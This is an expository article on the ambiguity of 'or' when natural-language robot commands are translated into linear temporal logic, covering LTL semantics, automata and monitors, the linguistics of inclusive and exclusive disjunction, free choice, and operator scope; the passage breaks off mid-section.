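# The ambiguity of "or" when natural-language instructions are translated into temporal logic

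## From an instruction to a formula that judges behaviour

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how things unfold over time. Its formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of states, rather than of a single state as in ordinary logic, so they can express that something happens eventually, never, or only after something else. Pnueli introduced the operators for "eventually" and "always" to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). He wanted to reason about programs like operating systems, which keep responding to requests and never deliver a final answer. He remarked in passing that the same treatment fits anything that changes in discrete steps, and his examples included programs for driving robots.

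People give robots instructions in words, but planning software needs a specification with exactly one meaning. In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented Lang2LTL, a system that uses language models to translate navigation commands into LTL. They tried it on a four-legged robot in rooms with landmarks such as a bookshelf, desks and a couch. One of their test commands was "Go to bookshelf, alternatively go to metal desk", or, more plainly, "go to the bookshelf or the metal desk". This is about as simple as an instruction containing a choice can be, but it is still ambiguous.

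### Propositions and traces

To judge what a robot did, we must first decide what to record. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step. The example needs two, *b* ("the robot is at the bookshelf") and *d* ("the robot is at the desk"). In Lang2LTL, each proposition has a function that takes the robot's state and returns 1 or 0, for instance by testing how close the robot is to the landmark.

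*SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents that receive their tasks as LTL formulas, gathers such tests into one labelling function *L*, which maps a state *s* to the set *L*(*s*) of all propositions true in it. If the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its trace is the sequence *L*(s₀) *L*(s₁) *L*(s₂)… Suppose the robot starts in the hall, drives to the desk, returns to the hall and ends at the bookshelf. Its trace is

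∅ {d} ∅ {b}

where ∅ is the empty set: neither proposition holds. Speed, route and battery level have all dropped out. A formula over *b* and *d* cannot distinguish two runs that differ only in those respects.

### The operators and their truth conditions

A formula is true or false at each position of a trace, counting from 0, and it is true of the whole trace when it is true at position 0. In the table, *p* stands for any atomic proposition, and φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

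| Formula | Read as | True at position *i* exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | p is in the set at position *i* |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false at *i* |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | φ and ψ are both true at *i* |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | at least one of φ, ψ is true at *i* |
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at *i* + 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some *j* ≥ *i* |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every *j* ≥ *i* |
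| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some *j* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every *k* with *i* ≤ *k* < *j* |

Some operators on the list are redundant, since F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ. Two details of the conditions cause trouble in practice. The first is that *j* may equal *i*, so the present counts as part of the future, and a robot that starts at the bookshelf satisfies F b without moving. Pnueli adopted this convention deliberately. The second is that φ U ψ is false if ψ never becomes true. The weaker operator W, or "weak until", is also true if φ holds for ever and ψ never does.

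These conditions are easy to get wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about LTL, found that some people mixed up which state an X refers to. Some other answers made sense only if the person had assumed that they could skip the beginning of a trace before checking the formula. But a formula is evaluated from the start of the trace, so *b* without an F in front describes only position 0.

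Working through three short traces by hand shows the operators apart.

| Trace | F b | F d | F b ∨ F d | G ¬d | ¬d U b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ ∅ {b} ∅ (bookshelf only) | true | false | true | true | true |
| ∅ {d} ∅ {b} (desk, then bookshelf) | true | true | true | false | false |
| ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ (never leaves the hall) | false | false | false | true | false |

The formula in the last column, "not at the desk until at the bookshelf", is true on the bookshelf-only trace because *b* first holds at position 2 and *d* is absent at positions 0 and 1. It is false when the robot goes to the desk first, because *d* holds at position 1 and *b* does not hold until position 3. It is also false when the robot stays in the hall, even though the robot never goes to the desk, because U requires *b* to hold at some point. With W in place of U, the formula would be true on that trace.

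The traces in the table are finite because errands end, whereas standard LTL uses infinite traces, which suit programs that run for ever. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists planning among the fields where finite traces fit better. De Giacomo and Vardi worked out what changes in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. X φ is false at the last position, whatever φ is, because there is no next step. GF φ and FG φ both mean that φ holds at the last step, whereas on an infinite trace GF φ means that φ holds infinitely often. A formula without X has the same truth value on a finite trace as on the infinite trace made by repeating the last set for ever, as if the robot stayed put at the end.

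Signal temporal logic (STL) applies these operators to real-valued signals, so a basic statement may be "the distance to the desk is below half a metre". It also adds time bounds to the operators. For example, F[0,10] φ is true when φ holds at some time within the next 10 seconds.

### From formula to verdict

A robot's position in the hall at step 2 does not show whether it has already been to the desk, so checking the formula requires some memory. An automaton provides this memory. It is a machine with finitely many states that starts in a fixed state and either changes state or stays in the same one each time it reads the next set of the trace. Two states are enough for F b ∨ F d. The automaton starts in "waiting", moves to "done" on the first set that contains *b* or *d*, and stays there. F b ∧ F d takes four states, because the automaton must distinguish "neither yet", "bookshelf only",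 "desk only" and "both". ¬d U b takes three, "waiting", "done" and "failed". On the trace ∅ {d} ∅ {b}, its automaton moves to "failed" at the second set and stays there, which agrees with the table.

For every LTL formula on finite traces, as *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) notes, one can construct a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. The automaton reads the trace and accepts it if it finishes in an accepting state. Infinite traces have no final state, so they are usually checked with a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often while reading it. Several types of automaton can be used, and the choice affects the computation required. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) avoids deterministic Rabin automata because their size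 can grow doubly exponentially in the length of the formula.

A planner uses the automaton by combining it with a model of the environment. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) gives the standard construction. Each state of the combined system pairs the robot's location with the automaton's current state, so a task that depends on past events becomes an ordinary problem of reaching the right pairs. Liu and colleagues gave their formulas to a planner of this sort, which has the benefit of detecting impossible commands. Given "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter", the planner found that no behaviour could satisfy the formula and aborted the run.

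In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, the formula sets the target. *PlatoLTL* (2026) defines the quantity to maximise as the satisfaction probability of φ under a policy π,

P(π ⊨ φ) = E[1(τ ⊨ φ)],

which means: score each trajectory τ that the policy produces as 1 if it satisfies φ and 0 if it does not, then take the average. To give the agent a signal along the way, *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) converts the automaton into a reward machine, which in its simplest form pays 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere.

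A monitor evaluates a run in progress, one observation at a time. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that outputs "true" once every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" once every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" until then. A monitor for F b ∨ F d stays inconclusive while the robot is in the hall and switches to "true" when the robot first reaches either landmark. It can never output "false", because a robot that has reached neither landmark could still reach one later. A monitor for G ¬d outputs "false" as soon as the robot visits the desk, but it can never output "true", because after any finite run without a visit the robot could still go there.

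After the translation, the planner, learner and monitor use only the formula, so any mistake about the meaning of the English sentence becomes part of the definition of success.

### Formulas as sets of traces

Because each trace either satisfies a formula or does not, a formula φ picks out a set of traces, its language:

L(φ) = { ρ : ρ ⊨ φ }.

*On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) states the definition in this form for finite traces, and it carries over to infinite ones. A formula φ accepts a trace exactly when the trace belongs to L(φ). The logical connectives then correspond to set operations, with ∨ as union, ∧ as intersection and ¬ as complement.

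De Giacomo and Vardi define a formula φ as implying ψ if every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, that is, if L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ). If the inclusion holds in that direction only, ψ is the wider formula, because it accepts every trace that φ accepts and some others. In the table of traces, F b is wider than ¬d U b. "Not at the desk until at the bookshelf" requires the robot to reach the bookshelf, so every trace that satisfies ¬d U b also satisfies F b, while the trace ∅ {d} ∅ {b} satisfies F b but not ¬d U b. F b ∨ F d is wider still, because it also accepts a robot that goes to the desk and stops. Some formulas can't be ordered this way. F b and F d accept some of the same traces, but each also accepts traces that the other rejects.

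Two formulas satisfied by the same set of traces are logically equivalent, even if they are written differently, so it makes sense to count one reading of a sentence for each distinct set of traces.

Software can carry out the comparison. The formula φ implies ψ exactly when no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ. Any trace that does satisfy it is a distinguishing trace, a concrete case on which the two formulas disagree. For example, the trace ∅ {d} distinguishes F b ∨ F d from F b. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case, but commands tend to yield manageable formulas. Those in Lang2LTL's own data average about 19 symbols, and Liu and colleagues used an off-the-shelf equivalence checker to make sure that no formula in their harder tests was equivalent to one in the training data.

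### What the translation has to decide

In LTL, as in propositional logic, ∨ is always inclusive, so a disjunction is true when either side is true or both are. A writer who wants exactly one alternative to hold has to express that with ⊕ or an added negation.

Brackets determine which parts of a formula ∨ joins. F(b ∨ d) is true if the robot is at the bookshelf or the desk at some step. Moving one bracket gives (F b) ∨ d, which is true if the robot is at the bookshelf at some step or starts at the desk. The trace ∅ {d}, in which the robot is at the desk only at the second step, satisfies F(b ∨ d) but violates (F b) ∨ d. Lang2LTL avoids brackets by writing each operator before its arguments, so the two formulas become F ∨ b d and ∨ F b d. The translator still has to choose between them, but now does so through the order of the symbols. People who write LTL by hand also make bracketing mistakes.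 The grading scheme in *Little Tricky Logic* has one label for formulas that are correct except for missing parentheses, and a separate one for formulas that correctly express a reading of the English that the question did not intend.

Different bracketings of a sentence can have the same meaning. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool with which users correct a language model's translation piece by piece, and gives "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as a sentence whose operator precedence a human has to settle. The two candidate formulas, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a), are both equivalent to a W b, but only comparing the sets of traces they accept shows that the choice between them doesn't affect the meaning.

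"Go to the bookshelf or the desk" is less fortunate. It raises at least three questions that a formula cannot leave open:

- May the robot visit both? The trace ∅ {d} ∅ {b} either counts as success or it does not.
- What does "or" join? It may connect two places within a single errand or two complete errands, and the difference can start to matter as soon as the sentence also contains a word like "always" or a further instruction such as "and then go to the couch".
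- What holds afterwards? Once the robot has reached the bookshelf, the desk may be off limits from then on, or the robot may have to stay where it is, or the instruction may be over and place no condition on what follows.

A person who hears the sentence can leave these questions open until they matter, or ask. Translating it as F b ∨ F d settles them, because the formula allows the robot to visit both places and remains satisfied whatever the robot does after it first reaches one of them.

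## Inclusive and exclusive "or" in a command

The formula F b ∨ F d lets the robot visit both the bookshelf and the desk. Some people would object that a speaker who was happy with both would have said so. The formula mistranslates the command if "not both" is part of what "or" means, but it may be right if hearers only tend to infer "not both". Linguists and philosophers have argued over this for decades, but mostly about statements, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to commands.

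### One "or" or two

The philosopher Grice, in *Studies in the way of words*, held that the English "or" means what ∨ means, and that anything further comes from the way people cooperate in conversation. Under his maxim of Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires. The linguist Laurence Horn added the idea of a scale, a set of words ranked by strength, such as "or" and "and". "And" is stronger because "A and B" implies "A or B", but not vice versa. According to *The why and how of experimental pragmatics* (2007), a speaker who chooses the weaker statement typically conveys that the stronger one is false. This inference is called a scalar implicature.

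The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunction* (2016) sets out the reasoning for "Mary is patriotic or quixotic":

1. If the speaker had known that Mary was both, she should have said "and".
2. So she does not know that Mary is both.
3. She has an opinion on the matter: either she believes that Mary is both, or she believes that Mary is not both.
4. So she believes that Mary is not both.

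Step 3 is the weak step. People usually say "or" because they don't know which alternative is true, so there is little reason to expect them to know whether both are. Several writers have concluded that Grice's reasoning stops at step 2.

A speaker can take back an implicature. *Scalar implicatures in complex sentences* (Sauerland, 2004) gives the example of saying that Kai had peas or broccoli, then adding that he possibly had both. The addition would contradict the first statement if "or" meant "one and not the other".

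On the rival view, English has two words spelled "or", one inclusive and one exclusive, and Sauerland's speaker is using the inclusive one. Pelletier, in *OR*, found this view in twenty-one logic textbooks and in work by the linguists McCawley and Hurford. Most dictionaries recognised only the exclusive word. Grice replied that an exclusive "or" should stay exclusive under negation. You could then say "It is not the case that Mary invited John or Bill" on the grounds that she had invited both, but people don't use the sentence that way. Pelletier makes the same argument with "Coffee or tea comes with the meal". Its negation is "Neither coffee nor tea comes with the meal". If the "or" were exclusive, the negation would be "Coffee comes with the meal exactly when tea does", which is clearly wrong.

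Hurford argued that there are two words "or", one inclusive and one exclusive. He started from the observation that some sentences sound odd because one alternative implies the other, such as "John is an American or a Californian". "Salami or pastrami, or both" sounds fine, even though "both" would imply "salami or pastrami" if that "or" were inclusive, so Hurford concluded that it must be exclusive. Singh reports Gazdar's answer that other scalar words escape the oddity in the same way, as in "some or all". The implicature of the weaker alternative is enough to separate it from the stronger one, so no second "or" is needed.

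The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Grice's case against the existence of two English words "or", one inclusive and one exclusive, close to conclusive. That case does not rule out a subtler ambiguity. Some linguists think a sentence can contain a silent operator, close in meaning to "only", which strengthens "A or B" to "A or B and not both". On this view, the ambiguity is in the sentence rather than the word, and the reading depends on whether and where the hearer supplies the operator.

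### From "need not" to "must not"

Suppose someone tells the robot to go to the bookshelf or the desk. If she had wanted it to visit both, she would have said "and", so she does not require both. Step 3 is unproblematic here, because people generally know what they are asking for. But it follows only that the robot *need not* visit both, not that visiting both is forbidden. F b ∨ F d already makes the second visit optional, since a robot that visits one place and stops satisfies the formula. To get a ban, the hearer has to read "not both" as part of the command, as in "make sure that you visit one and not the other".

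Pelletier says something similar about offers. A restaurant that offers coffee or tea meets its obligation by serving one of them. Customers expect a refusal if they ask for both, but he thinks they learned this from restaurants, not from the word "or". He admits that his hardest case is a mother who tells her child, "You may have cake or cookies, make a choice." One of his replies is that the child might take the cake, finish the homework quickly and receive a cookie as a reward, without the mother contradicting herself. This doesn't seem very convincing, because a new permission covers the cookie. A better reply is that "make a choice" supplies the exclusivity, which suggests that "cake or cookies" alone leaves open whether the child may have both.

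So there is a reasonable case for reading a bare "or" in a command inclusively, but it rests on an argument about what speakers would have said, and people may not follow that argument.

### How often people hear "not both"

In *Do Languages Have Exclusive Disjunctions?*, Nicolae, Petrenco and colleagues (2024) tested 564 native speakers of English, French, Romanian, Russian and Greek, including 90 English speakers. Participants watched a guessing game in which Henry sees a picture with a caption such as "Amelia is going to a birthday party" and guesses, "She will bring a bouquet or balloons." The next picture shows Amelia with both, and the participant says whether the guess was right. "No" counts as an exclusive reading. The researchers used guesses because "or" sounds odd for a separate reason when speakers describe something they have already seen, since they should know what happened.

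Each participant saw only one form of disjunction, in three of these critical items, along with six control items and eighteen fillers. For plain "or" and its counterparts, the rate of "No" answers ranged from 20% in Romanian to 54% in Greek, with English in between. Longer forms, such as "either … or" and French *soit … soit*, mostly had higher rates, with eight of the nine between 60% and 75%. The increase from "or" to "either … or" in English was statistically significant. No form in any language was exclusive for all participants.

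Pelletier had proposed almost exactly this test. In his example, he said "I'll either be with Arlene or with Suzi tonight", went to a bar with Arlene, met Suzi there and spent the evening with both. He thought it was clear that nobody would call his sentence false, but many of the 2024 participants would have. Their answers are compatible with "or" having only an inclusive meaning, with the exclusive reading coming from an implicature, but they show that we can't rely on everyone to interpret the sentence as Pelletier did.

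The participants' consistency may matter most for commands. About 80% of them gave the same answer to all three critical items. With the plain forms, 54% always accepted the guess and 25% always rejected it. The disagreement is therefore largely between people, so a robot that learns what one user means by "or" may misinterpret the next user.

The percentages also depend on the situation:

- *C-Command in the Grammars of Children with High Functioning Autism* reviews studies of sentences like "Every child took a tiger or a dinosaur", said when one of three children took both. Adults reject this as a description but accept it in a bet or when the outcome is uncertain. In one experiment, children accepted the description 71% of the time. The finding about bets sits awkwardly with the guessing game, where Henry was just as uncertain and many people still marked him wrong.
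- *Making disjunctions exclusive* treats "not both" as the product of extra effort. Its experiments made people wait three seconds before answering, or emphasised the word by printing it as "OR" or stressing it in speech.
- Nicolae and Sauerland found that people were less inclined to infer "not both" from plain "or" when the same experiment also contained "either … or", as Nicolae and colleagues report. A list of instructions that uses both forms may have the same effect.
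- The measuring instrument has an influence too. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* shows that the estimate changes with the number of answers on offer and with the assumptions that connect an answer to an implicature.

These experiments show that neither reading is rare, but none of them had participants judge whether somebody had obeyed an order. The figures therefore do not measure how many users would be annoyed by a robot that visited both places.

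Nicolae and Sauerland write in *A contest of strength* that "or" and "either … or" both support the "not both" inference, though speakers feel that the two forms differ. Nicolae and colleagues suggest that "either" matters because it makes each alternative easier to stress separately. This raises the question of whether both might be true, which makes the speaker's failure to say "and" more noticeable. They call parts of this account speculative, and it doesn't explain why the Greek forms hardly differed.

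People who design formal languages often fix the meaning of "or" by convention. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) defines a restricted English in which "or" is inclusive and "either … or" is exclusive. *FOLIO* (2022), a dataset that pairs English sentences with first-order logic, also reserves "either-or" for exclusive disjunction and uses "A or B" or "A or B, or both" for inclusive disjunction. It adds "or both" only where the writers think it important, and otherwise relies on a language model to work out the meaning. Such a convention works well for writers who know it, but an ordinary user who says "either" may not be following it. In the 2024 experiments, between a quarter and 40% of the answers were inclusive for most of the longer forms.

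### Free choice and the burnt letter

The hearer of an order with "or" usually also infers that they may choose between the options. Aloni, in *Utility and implicatures of imperatives*, writes that "Do x or y!" implies "You may do x and you may do y." Linguists call this inference free choice. It is independent of exclusivity, because permission to do each thing doesn't determine whether you may do both.

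Ross noticed in 1941 that free choice conflicts with the elementary rule of logic that A implies "A or B". In LTL, if *p* stands for posting a letter and *r* for burning it, every trace that satisfies F p also satisfies F p ∨ F r. But "Post this letter" does not imply "Post this letter or burn it". Aloni points out in *On choice-offering imperatives* that if it did, someone told to post the letter would be justified in burning it.

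The paradox is less mysterious when viewed in terms of sets of traces. L(F p) ⊆ L(F p ∨ F r) holds because anyone who has posted the letter has done at least one of the two things. That doesn't make it acceptable to replace one order with the other. Although weakening a true statement preserves its truth, weakening an order before it is carried out changes what counts as obeying it. Software that simplifies a specification can therefore safely replace a formula with an equivalent one, but not with a weaker one.

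Permissions produce a worse result. *Free choice and homogeneity* (Goldstein, 2019) gives a short version of a proof by Kamp. The proof starts from "You may go to the beach." Going to the beach implies going to the beach or the cinema, so by the usual rules for "may", you may go to the beach or the cinema. Free choice then implies "You may go to the cinema." The same steps derive any permission from any other, so at least one step must be rejected.

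One response is to treat free choice as an implicature, which would make the final step invalid. This view is supported by the fact that free choice disappears under negation. "No one is allowed to eat the cake or the ice-cream" bans each of them, not just the combination. Other responses change the meaning assigned to the sentence. In Aloni's *Free choice, modals, and imperatives* (2007), "or" introduces a set of alternatives, and "may" or the imperative applies to its members. Aloni and Ciardelli, in *A logical account of free choice imperatives*, treat an imperative as a partial specification of a set of options. "Post it" therefore does not imply "post it or burn it", because the two present different options.

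LTL has no operator for "may", and each trace passes or fails by itself. We can still ask of a whole specification whether it leaves an option open, by checking whether it accepts any trace that takes that option. F b ∨ F d leaves both open. Now suppose that another instruction adds "never go to the desk". The combined formula is

(F b ∨ F d) ∧ G¬d, which is equivalent to F b ∧ G¬d.

The planner that rejected "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter" would find no contradiction here, because some behaviour satisfies the formula, and it would send the robot to the bookshelf. A person would wonder why the speaker had offered the desk. To catch this conflict, a program has to test the specification together with F b and then, separately, with F d. Booth argues in *Independent Alternatives* that hearers infer not only that each alternative is possible but also that the alternatives are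 independent. The stricter test would add F d ∧ G¬b to the specification, and it fails if, say, the only route to the desk goes past the bookshelf.

An "or" in a command does not always offer a choice. Kaufmann describes the view that it does as received wisdom and disputes it. According to *Free choice and other reasons for disjunctions*, the alternatives match distinctions that the speaker may or may not be able to spell out, and free choice arises when the hearer's preferences decide between them. For example, if *o* means that the reading room is open at the start, "Take it to the bookshelf or the desk, depending on whether the reading room is open" translates to (o → F b) ∧ (¬o → F d). A robot given the goal F b ∨ F d instead could go to the wrong place and still satisfy its goal.

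The formula F b ∨ F d can also be too narrow. Ariel and Mauri (2018) claim that in the most frequent reading of "or", the alternatives only point to a broader category the speaker has in mind. Someone who asks for "a cloth or a towel" to deal with a spill would probably be happy with a sponge.

### Writing "exactly one" in LTL

Suppose the user has confirmed that she wants one destination and not both. In propositional logic, the only formula for this, up to equivalence, is φ ⊕ ψ, short for (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (ψ ∧ ¬φ). In LTL we also have to say when exactly one alternative should hold, and three plausible formulas have different meanings.

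- **F b ⊕ F d:** over the whole trace, the robot visits exactly one of the places.
- **F(b ⊕ d):** at some step, the robot is at exactly one of the places.
- **(¬d U b) ∨ (¬b U d):** the robot reaches one of the places without having been at the other before.

| Trace | F b ∨ F d | F b ⊕ F d | F(b ⊕ d) | (¬d U b) ∨ (¬b U d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ {b} ∅ ∅ (bookshelf only) | true | true | true | true |
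| ∅ {d} ∅ {b} (desk, then bookshelf) | true | false | true | true |
| ∅ {b, d} ∅ ∅ (both at the same step) | true | false | false | true |

Only F b ⊕ F d rejects the robot that goes to the desk and then to the bookshelf. Expanding ⊕ and replacing ¬F with G¬ shows why:

F b ⊕ F d ≡ (F b ∧ G¬d) ∨ (F d ∧ G¬b).

Each half requires one place and bans the other for the entire trace.

If the robot cannot be in both places at once, F(b ⊕ d) is equivalent to F(b ∨ d), despite its exclusive "or". The formula b ⊕ d is the same as (b ∨ d) ∧ ¬(b ∧ d), and ¬(b ∧ d) is true at every position by assumption, so b ⊕ d and b ∨ d have the same truth value at every position. One is therefore true at some position exactly when the other is. F(b ∨ d) is also equivalent to F b ∨ F d, because b ∨ d holds at some position exactly when *b* holds at some position or *d* does.

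The formula with U is equivalent to F(b ∨ d) on every trace, even if the places overlap. If ¬d U b is true, then *b* holds at some point, and if ¬b U d is true, then *d* does, so F(b ∨ d) is true in both cases. For the other direction, suppose that F(b ∨ d) is true and let *j* be the first position at which *b* or *d* holds. Neither holds before *j*, so ¬d U b is true if *b* holds at *j*, and ¬b U d is true if *d* does. A robot that reaches either place must reach one of them no later than the other, so the formula requires only that the robot reach at least one place.

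Two propositions can be true at once in a system like Lang2LTL, where a proposition can be a test of distance and a robot may stand close to two landmarks. F(b ⊕ d) is then stricter than F(b ∨ d), but it still allows the robot to visit both. It accepts the trace ∅ {b} {b, d}, because the robot is at only the bookshelf in the second step.

The position of ⊕ depends on where a hearer adds "not both". Adding it to the whole order gives (F b ∨ F d) ∧ ¬(F b ∧ F d), which is F b ⊕ F d. Adding it under "eventually" gives F((b ∨ d) ∧ ¬(b ∧ d)), which is F(b ⊕ d). Nicolae and colleagues point out that the same choice arises in "Every student will visit Paris or Berlin". A hearer may conclude that not every student will visit both cities, or that no student will visit both.

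F b ⊕ F d can be stricter than the user wants. If the robot goes to the bookshelf and its next errand takes it to the desk, the formula is false, even though the user probably wanted to limit only this errand to one destination. A time limit helps. In STL, F[0,600] b ⊕ F[0,600] d requires the robot to visit exactly one of the two places within the first ten minutes and doesn't restrict where it goes afterward.

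### Three alternatives

Repeating ⊕ does not extend exclusive "or" to lists of three or more alternatives, because a chain of ⊕ is true when an odd number of its parts are true, wherever the brackets go. Let *c* mean that the robot is at the couch, and consider F b ⊕ F d ⊕ F c. On a trace that visits all three places, the first two parts give true ⊕ true, which is false, and false ⊕ true is true. The formula therefore accepts a robot that visits all three places or just one, but rejects one that visits two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same fact to show that repeated ⊕ cannot be the meaning of the French *soit lundi soit mardi soit mercredi* ("Monday or Tuesday or Wednesday").

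A correct formula for "exactly one" requires at least one visit and rules out every pair:

(F b ∨ F d ∨ F c) ∧ ¬(F b ∧ F d) ∧ ¬(F b ∧ F c) ∧ ¬(F d ∧ F c).

With *n* alternatives there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four places need six exclusions and ten places need forty-five.

### When the verdict arrives

A monitor for F b ∨ F d outputs "true" on the first arrival, but a monitor for F b ⊕ F d can never output "true" on an infinite trace. Appending {b} and then {d} to any finite prefix of a trace makes F b ⊕ F d false on every continuation, so no finite prefix can confirm it. Its monitor outputs "inconclusive" until the robot has visited both places, and "false" from then on.

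It helps to split the formula in two:

F b ⊕ F d ≡ (F b ∨ F d) ∧ (G¬b ∨ G¬d).

The robot can complete the left-hand part in finite time. It can only break the right-hand part or continue not to break it.

On finite traces, the verdict on the exclusive formula depends on where the trace stops. The automaton for F b ⊕ F d has the same four states as the one for F b ∧ F d, but accepts in "bookshelf only" and "desk only" instead of "both". The trace ∅ {d}, which ends when the robot reaches the desk, satisfies the formula, but ∅ {d} ∅ {b}, which continues as the robot drives back to its charger past the bookshelf, does not. Anyone who uses the exclusive formula on finite traces therefore has to decide when the errand is over. That decision makes no difference to F b ∨ F d once the robot has reached the bookshelf or the desk.

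### "Never visit the bookshelf or the desk"

Most English speakers would take this as a ban on both places, G¬b ∧ G¬d, which is equivalent to ¬(F b ∨ F d). Negation also explains why hearers don't infer "not both" here. "Not A or B" is a stronger claim than "not A and B", so a speaker who says "or" under a negation has already made the more informative statement, and the hearer has no stronger one to rule out.

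In a second reading, "or" joins two complete prohibitions, "never visit the bookshelf" or "never visit the desk", which gives G¬b ∨ G¬d. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this reading with "We didn't close the door or the window", said by someone who isn't sure which of them is still open. The reading is less preferred in English. According to Szabolcsi's work, many speakers of Hungarian, Russian, Italian and French accept only this reading of the corresponding sentence in their language, so translating a safety rule word for word from one of those languages can change what it forbids.

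G¬b ∨ G¬d is the wider formula. The trace ∅ {d}, in which the robot visits the desk but stays away from the bookshelf, satisfies it but violates G¬b ∧ G¬d. Allowing this trace may be far from what the speaker wanted. Someone who says "Don't open the left valve or the right valve, I forget which" has one particular valve in mind, but a disjunction of this form lets the robot open either one as long as it never opens the other. A sensible person would leave both alone. G¬b ∧ G¬d is cautious in the same way, but it rules out any other task that requires visiting the desk or the bookshelf.

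An exclusive "or" gives a very strange result here. Negating F b ⊕ F d produces

¬(F b ⊕ F d) ≡ (F b ∧ F d) ∨ (G¬b ∧ G¬d),

which accepts robots that visit both places or neither. A robot that strayed to the desk could make up for it by going to the bookshelf as well. This is Pelletier's coffee and tea again, and English speakers who really mean "both or neither" don't express it with a negated "or". The writers of *FOLIO* found the meaning cumbersome to put into words and settled on sentences like "John either works out and stretches, or he does neither".

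If ⊕ goes inside the negation, the formula is G¬(b ⊕ d). If the robot can't be at both places at once, b ⊕ d is the same as b ∨ d at every step, so the formula is the ordinary ban on both places. A translator that renders every "or" as ⊕ could therefore get this prohibition right or badly wrong, depending on where it puts the brackets.

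## What "eventually", "always" and "while" apply to when a sentence contains "or"

Even after the user has confirmed that "or" is inclusive, the translator has to decide where to put ∨. "Always stay at the bookshelf or the desk" could become G(b ∨ d), in which "always" applies to the whole choice, or G b ∨ G d, in which "or" joins two complete instructions that each contain an "always". The decision matters only for some operators, because with the others both placements give formulas that accept the same traces.

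### When the position of ∨ matters

Any trace that satisfies G b also satisfies G(b ∨ d), because b ∨ d is true wherever b is true. The same goes for G d, so G b ∨ G d implies G(b ∨ d). This argument also works for F, X and either side of U. The formula with ∨ inside the operator therefore accepts every trace that the formula with ∨ outside accepts, and we only need to check whether it accepts any others.

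| ∨ inside | ∨ outside | Relation | Accepted only with ∨ inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(b ∨ d) | F b ∨ F d | equivalent | none |
| X(b ∨ d) | X b ∨ X d | equivalent | none |
| GF(b ∨ d) | GF b ∨ GF d | equivalent | none |
| φ U (b ∨ d) | (φ U b) ∨ (φ U d) | equivalent | none |
| G(b ∨ d) | G b ∨ G d | inside is wider | {b} {d} |
| FG(b ∨ d) | FG b ∨ FG d | inside is wider | {b} {d} {b} {d} … for ever |
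| (b ∨ d) U c | (b U c) ∨ (d U c) | inside is wider | {b} {d} {c} |

Operators that distribute over ∨ usually do so because their operand has to be true at only one position. For F this can be any position on the trace, and for X it is the next one. The same applies to the right operand of U. The formula φ U (b ∨ d) is true if *b* or *d* is true at some position and φ is true at every earlier one. If *b* is true at that position, φ U b is true, and if *d* is true there, φ U d is true.

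If *b* ∨ *d* holds infinitely often (GF), then at least one of *b* and *d* must hold infinitely often. Suppose instead that each held only finitely often. Then there would be a last visit to the bookshelf and a last visit to the desk, and after the later of the two *b* ∨ *d* would never hold again, which contradicts the assumption.

G does not distribute over "or". On the two-step trace {b} {d}, G(b ∨ d) is true, but G b ∨ G d is false because *b* is false at position 1 and *d* is false at position 0. The left side of U doesn't either, because it must hold at every position before the right side becomes true. On {b} {d} {c}, the robot is at the bookshelf or the desk until it reaches the couch, but it doesn't stay at either one for the whole wait.

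FG φ means that φ holds from some point on, as in "settle at the bookshelf or the desk". On infinite traces, FG (b ∨ d) differs from FG b ∨ FG d only if the robot keeps alternating between the bookshelf and the desk forever. The trace {b} {d} {d} {d} … satisfies both formulas because it satisfies FG d. On finite traces, FG φ only means that φ holds at the last step, so FG distributes over ∨ and the ambiguity affects a robot on an endless patrol but not one running an errand.

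Kfoury (2018), in *Equivalences of LTL Formulas*, compares F with "some" and G with "every". If some guest is French or German, then some guest is French or some guest is German. But if every guest is French or German, it doesn't follow that they are all French or all German. F therefore distributes over ∨ and G does not, while the reverse holds for ∧.

STL gives the same pattern in numbers. The robustness of an STL formula is positive when a signal satisfies the formula and negative when the signal violates it. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which ∨ takes the larger of two values, F takes the largest value over its interval, and G takes the smallest. F and ∨ can be applied in either order because both take maxima, but the order of G and ∨ matters because G takes a minimum.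 Suppose the robot is one metre inside the bookshelf zone and one metre outside the desk zone at step 0, and the reverse at step 1. Over these two steps, G(b ∨ d) has robustness min(1, 1) = 1, while G b ∨ G d has robustness max(−1, −1) = −1.

The scope of the temporal operator therefore matters for "always A or B" but not for "eventually A or B". For example, a robot told to "keep the sample in the fridge or the freezer at all times" could move the sample back and forth every hour, thawing it each time, and still satisfy G(fridge ∨ freezer). G fridge ∨ G freezer requires the sample to stay in whichever one it starts in.

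The safety of "eventually" has limits:

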